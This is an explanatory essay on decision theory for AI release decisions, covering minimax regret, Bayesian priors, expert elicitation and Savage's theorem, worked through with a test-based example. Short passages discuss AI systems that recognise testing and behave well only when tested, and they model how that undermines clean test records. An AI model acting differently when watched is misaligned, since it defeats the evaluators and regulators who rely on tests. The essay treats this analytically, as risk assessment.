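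Measuring regret instead of loss doesn't change which rules are admissible or which rule a given prior favours, because it subtracts the same amount from every rule's average loss at a given harm rate. But it does change the least favourable prior, which for the two kinds of system is now 37%, where "release if no test fails" and "release if at most one test fails" tie. The minimax-regret rule uses the looser rule about 26% of the time, which makes the average regret 0.11 for both kinds of system.

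If the harm rate can be anything from 0 to 1, the least favourable prior for regret puts all its probability on two harm rates, about 64% on one near 0.0005 and about 36% on one near 0.0021. With 10,000 tests, these rates move to about 0.0008 and 0.0013. The prior makes the rule optimal, but nobody believes that a system's harm rate must be one of two exact values, or that those values depend on how many tests the developer plans to run.

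This also weakens one argument for Bayesian methods. Rougier infers from the complete class theorem that admissible rules obey the likelihood principle. Under this principle, one failure in a planned 1,000 tests should count the same as a first failure on the 1,000th test when testing was planned to stop at the first failure, because the probabilities of the two results vary with the harm rate in the same way. His proof assumes the same prior for both test plans, but the theorem supplies a prior for only one plan at a time. Someone using minimax regret can have an admissible rule for each plan even if the two rules correspond to different priors.

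### Infinitely many harm rates

The theorem above covers finitely many states, but a harm rate can take any value between 0 and 1. Duanmu and Roy review the case of infinitely many states, where the link between admissible rules and Bayes rules does not hold in general.

The standard example is estimating an unknown quantity, which could be any number, from one noisy measurement, *x*, with squared error as the loss. The obvious estimate, *x* itself, is admissible but is not a Bayes rule for any prior. If the noise has a variance of 1, a Bayesian with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero and a variance of *K* would use the estimate *Kx*/(*K* + 1), which is always closer to zero than *x*. This estimate approaches *x* as *K* increases, so the obvious estimate is a limit of Bayes rules.

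Under suitable conditions, every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules, but not every such limit is admissible. For example, Charles Stein showed in 1956 that when someone estimates three or more quantities at once and adds up the squared errors, another estimate dominates the obvious one. Statisticians have also tried "improper" priors, whose total probability is infinite, but these restore the link between Bayes rules and admissibility only under further conditions.

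Duanmu and Roy restore the equivalence between admissibility and Bayes optimality by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, show that a rule is admissible exactly when it is the best of the ordinary rules for a prior that gives every state a positive probability, which may be infinitesimal. The result requires almost no conditions on the decision problem.

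A developer deciding about a harm rate doesn't need infinitesimals. Duanmu and Roy also prove that every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some ordinary prior if the possible states form a closed and bounded range and the risk functions are continuous. Both conditions hold in the worked case, because harm rates run from 0 to 1 and the risk functions are continuous. Infinitesimals could be needed if the unknown quantity had no upper limit, such as the total damage a system might do.

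### Averages and quantiles

The comparisons so far have used a rule's average loss over repeated data sets. Manski and Tetenov see no compelling reason to look only at the average, and propose comparing the whole distribution of losses. They define one rule as better than another if it is never more likely to exceed a given level of loss, whatever the level and the harm rate, and is sometimes less likely to exceed it. They show that in problems like the worked case, the same rules are admissible under this definition as under average loss. With two actions, the loss at a given harm rate can take only two values, so the chance of choosing the worse action determines both the average and the whole distribution.

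A developer who judges rules by a single quantile of their loss gets a different result. The 90% quantile, for example, is a level of loss that a rule exceeds in at most 10% of repeated data sets.

| Decision rule | 90% quantile of loss, good system | 90% quantile of loss, bad system |
|---|---|---|
| Always withhold | 1 | 1 |
| Release if no test fails | 1 | 1 |
| Release if at most one test fails | 0.2 | 1 |
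| Always release | 0.2 | 4 |

By this measure, "release if at most one test fails" dominates the other three rules. It does as well as a developer who knows what kind of system they have, because it errs on a good system about 2% of the time and on a bad one about 9% of the time, and errors that rare do not affect the 90% quantile. Minimax also no longer favours "always withhold" alone, since the first three rules all have a worst value of 1.

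This result depends on the gap between the good and bad harm rates. Manski and Tetenov prove that no rule can do so well when the possible harm rates form a continuous range. As the harm rate rises, a cut-off rule's chance of releasing the system falls smoothly, so for some systems that chance is close to one half. Unless such a system is exactly at break-even, the rule makes the wrong choice about half the time.

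A quantile also doesn't show how large the rare losses are. The table would be the same if releasing a bad system caused a loss of 4 million instead of 4, as long as the rule released one no more than 10% of the time. A single quantile is therefore a poor guide when the main worry is a rare disaster.

Comparing average losses can also hide a higher chance of large losses. Manski and Tetenov simulated the James–Stein estimate, which dominates the obvious estimate of three quantities. When the true values were all zero, the James–Stein estimate had a lower average loss but was more likely to produce a loss above about 12. Someone who especially feared large errors could therefore have reason to keep the obvious estimate, even though it is dominated. In Wald's framework, they should account for that fear in the loss function.

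### Steinhardt and Yudkowsky

Steinhardt (2014), in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, argued that the theorem does not prove Bayesian methods are the best available, though it is often cited as proof. He accepted that for any decision rule there is a Bayesian one that does at least as well, but objected that the theorem doesn't help anyone find it. He wrote that it shows only that "every local optimum" is Bayesian, and that many local optima are horrible. He would rather use a rule that could be slightly improved but is close to the best one than a rule that nothing dominates but that performs badly.

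The worked case has examples of both. Suppose a developer releases the system if none of the first 900 tests fails and ignores the last 100. The average losses are 0.332 for a good system and 1.081 for a bad one. This rule is inadmissible because a rule that uses all 1,000 tests has slightly lower average losses, 0.331 and 1.079. That rule releases the system if no test fails, and with 11% probability if exactly one fails. "Always release" is admissible, but its average loss for a bad system is 4, so most people would prefer the inadmissible rule.

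Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, replied in the comments. He sees Bayesianism as a background theory of how evidence should work, and thinks that if a frequentist method performs well, there should be a Bayesian explanation. He said that to change his mind, someone would have to refute results such as the complete class theorem and the argument that a bettor with incoherent beliefs can be made to lose money for certain. He admitted that he understood the theorem less well than the other results and that it was probably not central to his view. But he thought that if every local optimum is Bayesian, there is something wrong with non-Bayesian rules.

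Yudkowsky also said he would give way if no method of reasoning could have found the Bayesian rule that beats a frequentist one in advance, just as none could have picked the winning lottery ticket. He didn't think Steinhardt had shown this. Steinhardt replied that minimax also produces local optima, but ones with useful guarantees, and that it provides a complete decision rule.

Yudkowsky has a point on the narrower question of dominated rules. Finding a rule better than the coin toss takes no luck, since anyone can write down "release if no test fails" and check it in advance. But a better rule is not always easy to find. Duanmu and colleagues discuss the Graybill–Deal estimate, a well-known way to combine measurements from several sources of unknown precision. Statisticians have studied it thoroughly but still don't know whether it is admissible, and nobody has found an estimate that dominates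 it.

The theorem doesn't count against frequentists in general, because they can also choose admissible rules. The minimax-regret rule in the worked case is one, and a frequentist can reach it without specifying a prior. Steinhardt is right that the theorem doesn't help in choosing among the 1,002 cut-offs. His talk of a global optimum is less helpful, because there isn't one until somebody uses a prior or a worst-case criterion to weigh losses from good systems against losses from bad ones. He says frequentists told him how to pick a prior he would be happy with, but in the worked case minimax loss gives a prior above 92%, which would not satisfy a developer with good reason to think the system is probably safe.

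An observer also cannot infer a person's beliefs from the rule they use, because the choice of rule depends on both the prior and the losses. If releasing a bad system had a loss of 40 instead of 4, "always withhold" would be the Bayes rule for any prior probability above about 48% that the system is bad. A regulator who withholds the system after 1,000 clean tests might be very pessimistic about it, or think a serious failure is much worse than the worked case assumes.

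The theorem is still useful for questioning such a regulator. If they accept the losses in the worked case and say that, before testing, the system was as likely to be good as bad, then refusing to release it is inconsistent with those views, and they should change the decision, the losses or the prior.

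## How does a subjective Bayesian decide on release?

A regulator who says the system was equally likely to be good or bad before testing has stated a prior. To decide on release, a subjective Bayesian states such a prior for the harm rate, updates it on the test results using Bayes' theorem, calculates each action's expected loss under the posterior, and takes the action with the smaller expected loss.

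With only two kinds of system, the update is a multiplication:

odds of a bad system after testing = odds before testing × (chance of the results from a bad system / chance of the results from a good one).

The regulator starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the system is bad. A clean record is 45 times as probable from a good system as from a bad one, so the odds fall to 1 to 45, a probability of about 2.2%. The expected loss from releasing is 0.978 × 0.2 + 0.022 × 4, or about 0.28. Withholding has a loss of 1, so the regulator should release. They should withhold only if the posterior probability of a bad system is above 21%, the point at which the two expected losses are equal.

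### The release condition

If the harm rate *p* can be anything from 0 to 1, the expected loss from releasing is the average of *p*/0.001 over the posterior. Dividing by 0.001 before averaging gives the same answer as dividing afterwards, so

expected loss from releasing = (posterior mean of *p*)/0.001.

This is below 1 exactly when the posterior mean harm rate is below the break-even rate of 0.001. A Bayesian in the worked case therefore releases the system if the mean is below that rate, and no other feature of the posterior affects the decision. The posterior mean is also the probability that the next use of the system causes a serious failure.

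*Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) applies the same shortcut at Amazon, where managers decide whether to launch a new supply-chain policy or roll it back. The loss is a weighted sum of the policy's effects on measures such as revenue and investment, plus a fixed cost for each action. Because the loss is linear in those effects, comparing the two actions requires only the effects' posterior means.

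### Three priors, one clean record

Statisticians often describe beliefs about a failure rate with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). They update it by adding the number of failures to *a* and the number of passes to *b*, so the initial *a* and *b* act like imagined failures and passes from before testing. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the posterior mean is *a*/(*a* + *b* + 1,000).

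The table shows three people with different priors. The first uses a uniform prior, which treats all harm rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The second uses the Jeffreys prior, which leads to the same conclusions whether one uses the harm rate or another scale, such as its logarithm. The third expects a harm rate of about 1 in 100 and gives that opinion the weight of 200 tests.

| Prior | *a*, *b* | Mean before testing | Mean after 1,000 clean tests | Expected loss from releasing | Action | Clean tests needed for release |
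|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.000998 | 0.998 | Release | 999 |
| Jeffreys | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.50 | Release | 500 |
| Centred on 1 in 100 | 2, 198 | 0.01 | 0.00167 | 1.67 | Withhold | 1,801 |

The third person starts with by far the lowest estimate of the harm rate, yet is the only one to withhold the system. Their prior is equivalent to having already seen two failures, which 1,000 clean tests are not enough to outweigh. The other two start with much higher estimates, but their priors are so weak that the data almost entirely determine their final estimates.

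With one failure in 1,000 tests, the posterior mean would be about 0.002 under the uniform prior and 0.0015 under Jeffreys' prior, so both people would withhold. In effect, they follow the rule "release if no test fails". The third person follows "always withhold", as someone using minimax loss would, but would release after enough tests without a failure.

Someone can think the harm rate is probably below break-even and still be right to withhold, because the decision depends on the posterior mean. Suppose the person with the uniform prior had seen only 900 clean tests. They would think there was a 59% chance that the harm rate was below the break-even rate of 0.001, but their posterior mean would be 0.0011, so they should withhold. The harm rate can't be below zero, but it could be several times break-even, and those high values raise the mean.

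### When loss is not proportional to the harm rate

The mean harm rate is enough to decide on release only if doubling the harm rate doubles the loss from releasing, which might not be true. Hospitals or security teams might manage a few failures a month, but ten times as many could overwhelm them and do more than ten times the damage.

Suppose the loss from releasing is the square of *p*/0.001. The break-even harm rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the expected loss now depends on the average of *p*², which equals the variance plus the square of the mean. After 1,000 clean tests, the expected loss is 1.99 under the uniform prior, 0.75 under Jeffreys' prior and 4.16 under the prior centred on 1 in 100. The person with the uniform prior now withholds, although their beliefs and the break-even rate are unchanged.

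The upper tail of the posterior can matter much more than this. Suppose one person is certain that the harm rate is 0.0005, while another thinks there is a 1 in 200 chance that it is 0.1 and otherwise expects no failures. Both have a mean of 0.0005, so both release under the original loss. Under the squared loss, the expected loss from releasing is 0.25 for the first person and 50 for the second.

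A thousand tests without harm would practically rule out a harm rate of 0.1 if the tests were typical of real use, so a posterior like the second person's would usually come from doubts about the tests.

### Getting a prior from experts

Elicitation turns an expert's knowledge into a probability distribution. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) accepts that such judgements are subjective but argues that people should make them as carefully and scientifically as possible.

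One method is Delphi, in which experts answer in rounds and see anonymous feedback on the group's answers between rounds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a modified version called IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. Asking for these separately is meant to reduce overconfidence.

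An analyst then looks for a distribution that fits the answers. Suppose an expert is 80% confident that the harm rate is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 100. A beta distribution with *a* = 1 and *b* = 230 fits well, and after 1,000 clean tests its mean is about 0.0008, so the expert should release. If the expert gave the same range with only 50% confidence, *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 50 would fit, and the mean after testing would be about 0.0004. Lower confidence makes the expert more willing to release, because clean tests shift a weaker opinion more.

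The analyst also has to combine different experts' answers. The analyst can weight the experts equally or use Roger Cooke's method, which gives more weight to those who do well on questions with known answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, point out that any scheme that ignores performance assumes that differences in performance between experts are due to chance and won't last. They examine this assumption using 49 studies.

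Suitable experts are scarce in AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used human experts for only one of its risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, and used language models instead for the others. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests such simulated panels and cites an earlier study in which their ratings correlated moderately with people's. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that this could be circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system that is being assessed. I also see a simpler problem for a release decision, which is that several simulated experts built on one model are closer to one opinion than to several.

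### Evidence other than test counts

In principle, a subjective Bayesian can use any evidence if someone can say how probable it would be at each harm rate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes this as a major attraction of Bayesian methods for AI, where evaluation data are limited. The difficulty is deciding how much each piece of evidence should count.

**Earlier systems.** Suppose a developer's previous model had 30 serious failures in 10,000 tests. The new model is similar but not identical, so the developer counts each old test as a tenth of a new one and adds 3 failures and 997 passes to Jeffreys' prior. After 1,000 clean tests of the new model, the posterior mean is about 0.00175, and the developer withholds a model it would have released under Jeffreys' prior alone. It would release the model only if each old test counted for less than about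 a fortieth of a new one.

Ng and Imbens estimate how much to borrow from past experiments instead of choosing a fraction by hand. They treat the effects of past policies as draws from a common distribution and use that distribution as the prior for the next policy. Their approach falls between assuming that every policy has the same effect, which they reject as unreasonable, and ignoring past experiments. Where it falls depends on how much past results varied.

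Across more than 70 real experiments, this prior raised the rate of statistically significant results by 38%, though that doesn't show that managers made better decisions. In 20 experiments, the treatment assignments were also shuffled so that the true effect was zero. Using the prior then reduced the mean squared error on one measure from 16,800 to 20, and the intervals still covered the true value about as often as before. This test favoured the prior, because it was centred near zero for that measure and so pulled the estimates towards the true value.

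In one of their two examples of launch decisions, a policy worsened both measures that the company cared about, so any reasonable weighting of the two led them to recommend rolling it back. The other policy cost money but improved customers' experience, so their recommendation depended on how much the company would pay for that improvement. An AI developer could use the same procedure, but would have far fewer earlier systems to learn from.

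**Mechanism studies** examine how a system produces its outputs, for example by tracing its internal computations. The regulator who began with even odds now puts the odds of a bad system at 1 to 45. A worrying discovery would have to be about 12 times as probable in a bad system as in a good one to change the decision from release to withholding. Nobody has a table of such ratios, so the regulator would have to judge this one too. If the discovery and the test results partly reflect the same facts, multiplying the odds by both ratios would count those facts twice.

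Participants in the workshop worried that models may recognise when they are being tested. Suppose the person with Jeffreys' prior initially gave a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system would pass every test but fail once in 100 real uses. After 1,000 clean tests, that probability rises to about 5%, just enough to push the overall mean harm rate above 0.001. The probability rises so much because Jeffreys' prior gives an ordinary system less than a 2% chance of a clean record. Someone who started with even odds between the good and bad systems expects clean records more often, so they would withhold the system only if their initial suspicion were at least about 3%.

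A **threat model** describes who might misuse a system and which steps they would have to complete. An analyst can estimate the chance of success at each step and multiply the results, but only if the steps are independent. Suppose an attack has two steps, and the system's chance of completing each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the two chances are unrelated, the attack succeeds 25% of the time on average. If a system that is good at one step is always good at the other, it succeeds 41% of the time. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, although AI capabilities tend to improve together.

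### Bayesian networks for cyber threats

A Bayesian network represents such connections as a diagram. Each node is an uncertain quantity, and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probabilities of another. When new evidence changes one node, an algorithm updates the rest.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using these networks to set and monitor thresholds for dangerous AI systems. They found that developers' existing thresholds mostly rely on yes-or-no cut-offs and vague terms such as "meaningful" uplift. They propose instead to break a threshold down into measurable quantities and to weight each expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations, as in the prior worth 200 tests.

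Their example is phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Their illustrative network links an AI system's language ability and the quality of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. They also cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked a link in automated AI phishing messages. The rate was about the same for messages from human experts and 12% for traditional phishing.

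Suppose such a network starts with a 50% chance that a new model's phishing messages succeed 54% of the time when they reach their targets, and a 50% chance that they succeed only 12% of the time. If filters stop nine in ten messages, each message sent has a 3.3% chance of success. If an evaluation then raises the probability of the higher success rate to 90%, that chance rises to about 5%.

The paper shows that one can break a threshold down in this way, but it does not estimate the risk of a real system or propose a numerical limit. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning evaluation results into the probabilities a network needs. They also treat how much risk is intolerable as a question for society, not statistics.

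### Savage's theorem

The best-known argument for deciding this way comes from Leonard Savage's 1954 book, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. Utility measures how good an outcome is, so a loss is a negative utility. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had earlier derived probabilities from betting behaviour by taking the value of money for granted, while John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived utilities by taking probabilities for granted.

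He considered a person choosing between acts, each of which leads to some consequence in every possible state of the world. He then set out seven postulates for the person's preferences. In rough terms:

- The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons never go in a circle.
- If two acts have the same consequences unless some event happens, the choice between them depends only on what they do if it happens. This is one form of what Savage called the sure-thing principle.
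- How much the person likes a consequence doesn't depend on which event produced it.
- Which of two events the person would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
- The person isn't indifferent between everything.

The other two are technical. One requires that the person can divide the possible states finely enough, for instance by imagining a long series of coin tosses, and the other deals with infinitely many consequences.

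Savage's theorem is that anyone whose preferences satisfy these postulates chooses as if maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. The preferences determine the distribution uniquely. For example, to find a regulator's probability that the system is bad, we could offer them a choice between a prize if it is bad and the same prize if a ball drawn at random from a bag of 100 is red. If the regulator is indifferent when 30 of the balls are red, their probability is 30%.

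Minimax regret conflicts with the theorem, whose first postulate requires a single ranking of acts that doesn't depend on which acts are available. Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can reverse the ranking of two others. Savage had helped to develop minimax regret, but in the preface to the revised edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" frequentist devices. He also admitted that the first edition had promised to justify such devices and had failed to do so.

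The words "as if" matter because the probabilities derived from someone's preferences need not be their actual beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out. The postulates are also open to dispute as standards of rationality. Shafer (1986) argued this in *Savage Revisited*, after decades of experiments had shown that people often violate them.

Someone who accepts every postulate needs only to have some prior and make decisions consistent with it. All three people in the table do this, though one withholds the system and the other two release it.

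## What are the objections to subjective priors, and how are they answered?

When different priors lead to opposite decisions from the same test results, anyone affected could ask why the developer's or regulator's prior should count. *Objections to Bayesian statistics* (Gelman, 2008) collects complaints of this kind. Gelman is a Bayesian, but he wrote the article in the voice of an imaginary opponent, who asks "why should I believe your subjective prior?"

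Kadane (2008), in *Comment on Article by Gelman*, replied that nobody has to accept another person's prior. Authors should explain why they chose a prior, and readers who find the reasons weak can ignore the paper. This works for scientific papers but not for AI releases, because people harmed by a system can't escape the harm by rejecting the developer's prior.

Critics disagree about where subjective priors are acceptable. Efron (1986), in *Why Isn't Everyone a Bayesian?*, thought them useful for personal decisions, such as those in business and law, but not for science, where colleagues need to know that the data were interpreted fairly. *Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis* (Matloff, 2025) records the two statisticians' argument about this on the social network X in March 2025. In it, Matloff accepts subjective priors for private purposes such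 as investing but rejects them for anything that affects the public. Releasing an AI system is a business decision that also affects the public.

Herman Chernoff, commenting on Efron's article, thought that some public decisions cannot avoid subjective priors. Governments have to act on questions like the safety of nuclear power without good data, and delay has drawbacks too. The analysis may need priors "based more on imagination than on real data", and Chernoff hoped that the resulting numbers would not impress the public too much.

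### How much data it takes to agree

Bayesians often reply that enough data will bring people's opinions together. The three beta priors used earlier let us work out how much is enough. Someone with parameters *a* and *b* releases the system after *n* clean tests if *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*) is below the break-even harm rate *t*, which means

*n* > *a*/*t* − *a* − *b*.

| Prior | Clean tests needed, break-even 1 in 1,000 | Clean tests needed, break-even 1 in a million |
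|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 500 | 500,000 |
| Uniform | 999 | 999,999 |
| Centred on 1 in 100 (the sceptic) | 1,801 | 1,999,801 |

In the worked case, the sceptic needs only 801 more clean tests to agree with the others. If a serious failure is bad enough to cancel the good done by a million uses, the sceptic needs about two million tests in total. At one test per second, these would take 23 days, which is feasible for automated tests but not for trials that need human specialists. The system would also have to be much safer than break-even to be likely to pass them all, since one with half the break-even harm rate would do so only 37% of the time.

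Even then, clean tests shrink the difference between the two estimates of the harm rate but not their ratio. After 1,000 clean tests, the sceptic's estimate is 3.3 times that of the person with Jeffreys' prior, and after 10,000 it is 3.9 times as high. The ratio rises towards 4 as both estimates approach zero. Failures bring the ratio down. After ten failures in 10,000 tests, it is only about 1.1. Testing therefore settles disagreements faster for systems that fail fairly often than for systems that have hardly failed at all, which are the ones release decisions usually concern.

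Gelman's list also includes a complaint from the statistician Andrew Ehrenberg, who said that a weak prior isn't worth having, a strong one makes new data pointless, and Bayesians avoid the issue when a prior is in between. Gelman (2008) answered in *Rejoinder* that the same prior can be strong in one case and weak in another. In his example, a statistician uses one prior to estimate the rate of a rare cancer in each of about 3,000 American counties. The estimate for a large county is close to its observed rate, while the estimate for a small one stays near the prior mean. Similarly, the sceptic's prior almost entirely determines their estimate after ten tests but hardly affects it after 100,000 tests if some of them fail.

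### Priors chosen for convenience

A developer who profits from release can choose a prior that favours it, and this may be hard to spot. Suppose the developer uses a beta prior with *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.99. Its mean is 1 in 100, the same as the sceptic's, so the developer seems just as pessimistic. But the prior has the weight of only one test, so ten clean tests lower its mean to 1 in 1,100. The developer then releases the system, even though a bad system would nearly always pass those ten tests too.

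Publishing the prior helps only if readers can see what it implies. Kadane values subjective Bayesian methods for making assumptions explicit and public, but few people would see a problem in the numbers 0.01 and 0.99. They would learn more from being told that the prior leads to release after ten clean tests and that, before any testing, it gives an 87% probability that the harm rate is below 1 in a million.

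Another safeguard is a sensitivity check, which repeats the analysis with several priors. Matloff objects that if the priors lead to the same result, the analysis is essentially frequentist, and if they lead to different results, nobody can say which one is correct. For a release decision, though, disagreement is useful because it shows that the evidence doesn't yet settle the question. In the worked case, it also shows that 801 more clean tests would settle it. However, whoever runs the check chooses the priors, so a developer could leave out the sceptic's.

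Having outsiders choose the prior is safer, although they have interests too. A regulator may expect more blame for a release that goes wrong than for blocking a useful system. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (Gelman and Hennig, 2017) proposes replacing the word "objectivity" with several qualities, including transparency, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality. A developer's published prior is transparent but not impartial, while a regulator's might be both and still have little connection to how often AI systems fail. Gelman points out that a prior can be informative without being subjective if it comes from relevant data, such as results from earlier systems.

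### Judgements inside frequentist methods

Sprenger (2017) argues in *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism* that the usual objections to subjective priors apply equally to standard frequentist methods. These objections are that priors let in values and biases, that scientists reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and that the results are unsuitable for policy. Harrell similarly told Matloff that the objectivity of frequentist methods is an old illusion.

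Manganelli (2016), in *Deciding with judgment*, identifies two places where judgement enters a frequentist test: the choice of hypothesis and the choice of confidence level. He considers an investor who keeps all her money in cash by default and buys shares only if the data give her enough reason to. The confidence level determines how often she is willing to abandon cash by mistake.

An AI release decision also needs a default assumption. Suppose two testers both use the conventional 5% level. The first assumes that the harm rate is at least the break-even rate of 1 in 1,000 unless the data show otherwise. This tester withholds the system after 1,000 clean tests, because a system at exactly that rate would pass them all 37% of the time. It would take 2,995 clean tests to bring that figure below 5%. The second tester assumes that the system is acceptable unless the data show otherwise. Clean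 tests can't count against that assumption, so this tester would release the system after only ten of them.

The number of clean tests the cautious tester needs also depends on the level. It is 2,302 at the 10% level and 4,603 at the 1% level. We can translate between levels and priors. For clean records, the 5% level gives the same answer as a beta prior with *a* = 3 and *b* = 3, and the sceptic acts like a tester who uses a level of about 16.5%. For his investment problem, Manganelli proves more generally that, given any prior, the confidence level can be set from the data so that the Bayesian and frequentist decisions are the same.

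Conventional significance levels still have an advantage over priors, because a developer who must use the 5% level and the cautious default cannot adjust either to suit one product. This protection comes from someone else fixing the standard in advance, and a regulator could fix a prior in the same way.

### Beliefs and long-run error rates

Wasserman (2008), in *Comment on Article by Gelman*, objects that Bayesian methods don't guarantee how often they will be right. Particle physicists he had talked to wanted intervals with guaranteed coverage, meaning that 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. He argues that if a Bayesian method lacks good coverage, one shouldn't use it, and if it has good coverage, one might as well use a frequentist method.

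In the worked case, the regulator who starts with even odds thinks a system with a clean record has a 2.2% chance of being bad. Suppose 90% of the systems submitted are bad. Out of 1,000 submissions, about 16 bad systems and 82 good ones would pass all their tests, so 17% of those released would be bad. The regulator's calculations would be correct, but the 2.2% figure would be far too low.

The rule "release if no test fails" guarantees that only 1.8% of bad systems are released, however many are submitted. But the regulator can't work out from this what share of released systems will be bad, because that also depends on how common bad systems are. A frequentist would need data on earlier systems to estimate that share, and a Bayesian without such data has to rely on judgement.

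The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the tests. Gelman points out that physicists' past intervals for physical constants did not, in general, contain the true value as often as claimed, because the measurements had systematic errors that the models left out. He admits that Bayesian intervals would probably have had the same problem. An AI release has a similar problem if the system fails more often in real use than in tests. If a bad system fails only a fifth as often in tests as in real use, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests rises from 1.8% to 45%.

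Kadane complains instead that frequentist guarantees refer to endless imaginary repetitions of one experiment. The forum post *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* answers that the repetitions needn't be imaginary, because one can ask how many intervals labelled 95%, on any subject, contain the truth. A regulator who assesses many AI systems could check their own probabilities this way, if someone records the failures after release.

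### How experts' forecasts about AI have fared

People disagree about catastrophic AI risk more than the priors in the worked case might suggest. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, estimated long-term risks to humanity. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Participants had months to debate and were offered rewards for persuading each other, but the two groups' estimates stayed far apart.

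Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but by 2025 the institute could score some short-term forecasts from the same tournament. Four of these were about AI progress, covering results on three benchmarks and whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the superforecasters had given 2.3% and the specialists 8.6%.

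Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. This is a reason not to give superforecasters' predictions about AI extra weight just because of their records on other subjects. But four questions are a small sample, and someone can predict benchmark scores well without knowing how much harm a system will do. In the worked case, a developer whose experts underestimate a system's abilities may also underestimate its harm rate, especially if the harm comes from misuse that requires skill.

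### Possibilities left out of the prior

No amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. Someone who is certain before testing that the system is good will release it even if it fails all 1,000 tests. The standard advice, known as Cromwell's rule, is to give every possibility at least a small prior probability. Even someone who puts the prior probability that the system is bad at 1 in a million would withhold it after six failures in 1,000 tests.

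Beta priors follow this advice, because they give some weight to every range of harm rates between 0 and 1. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* explains that in simple problems like this one, a Bayesian who gives the truth some weight will eventually reach it. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman gave counterexamples showing that in problems with infinitely many unknowns, this can fail for a large set of possible truths. Carefully chosen priors avoid the problem, but according to the post, summarising one's beliefs probably isn't enough to produce such a prior.

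A participant in the forum dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* gives the example of learning an unknown function. Any prior over all possible functions includes assumptions that whoever chose it may not have intended, and it gives most functions so little weight that no realistic amount of data could make them probable. An AI system's failures can be this complex, since the harm rate may depend on the language, the user's aims, the length of the conversation and many other things at once.

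The more serious omission in a release decision is often the possibility that the system behaves well only when someone is testing it. A developer who assumes that the tests are typical of real use gives this possibility zero weight, and more clean tests will only make the developer more confident. Gelman recommends checking whether a model fits the data and revising it if it doesn't, but a clean test record fits both a system that always behaves well and one that does so only during tests. To tell them apart, the developer would need evidence from real use or from studies of how the system works. Frequentists who make the same assumption about their tests face the same problem.

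### Expressing ignorance

A single probability can hide how little someone knows. Suppose two regulators both put the probability that a new system is bad at 50%. The first has records of 1,000 similar systems, half of which were bad. The second has no idea what share is bad and considers every share equally likely. Both then learn that another 20 similar systems were all bad. The first regulator's probability rises to only 51%, while the second's rises to 95%. After 1,000 clean tests of the new system, the first would release it and the second would withhold it.

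Bayesians can represent ignorance by how easily new evidence changes a probability. This information is in the full prior, so a regulator who reports only a single probability, such as 50%, leaves it out.

It is also hard to find a prior that represents complete ignorance. The table compares three candidates. The last is uniform on a logarithmic scale from 1 in a million to 1, so it gives each factor of ten the same weight.

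| Prior | Probability before testing that the harm rate is below 1 in 1,000 | Clean tests needed for release |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 999 |
| Jeffreys | 2% | 500 |
| Uniform on a logarithmic scale | 50% | 118 |

The uniform prior implies near certainty that the untested system is too dangerous, even though it might look neutral. The logarithmic prior gives equal probability to each side of break-even only because of where its lower limit is.

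Efron found a similar problem when estimating the product of two unknown quantities. Treating every value of each quantity as equally likely produced intervals for the product that were biased towards zero. He concluded that the right "objective" prior seems to depend on what one wants to estimate. This matters for threat models of two-step attacks. If the probability of success at each step is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the two probabilities are independent, there is a 33% chance that the whole attack succeeds less than one time in ten. Applying the same uniform prior directly to the whole attack's probability of success puts that chance at 10%.

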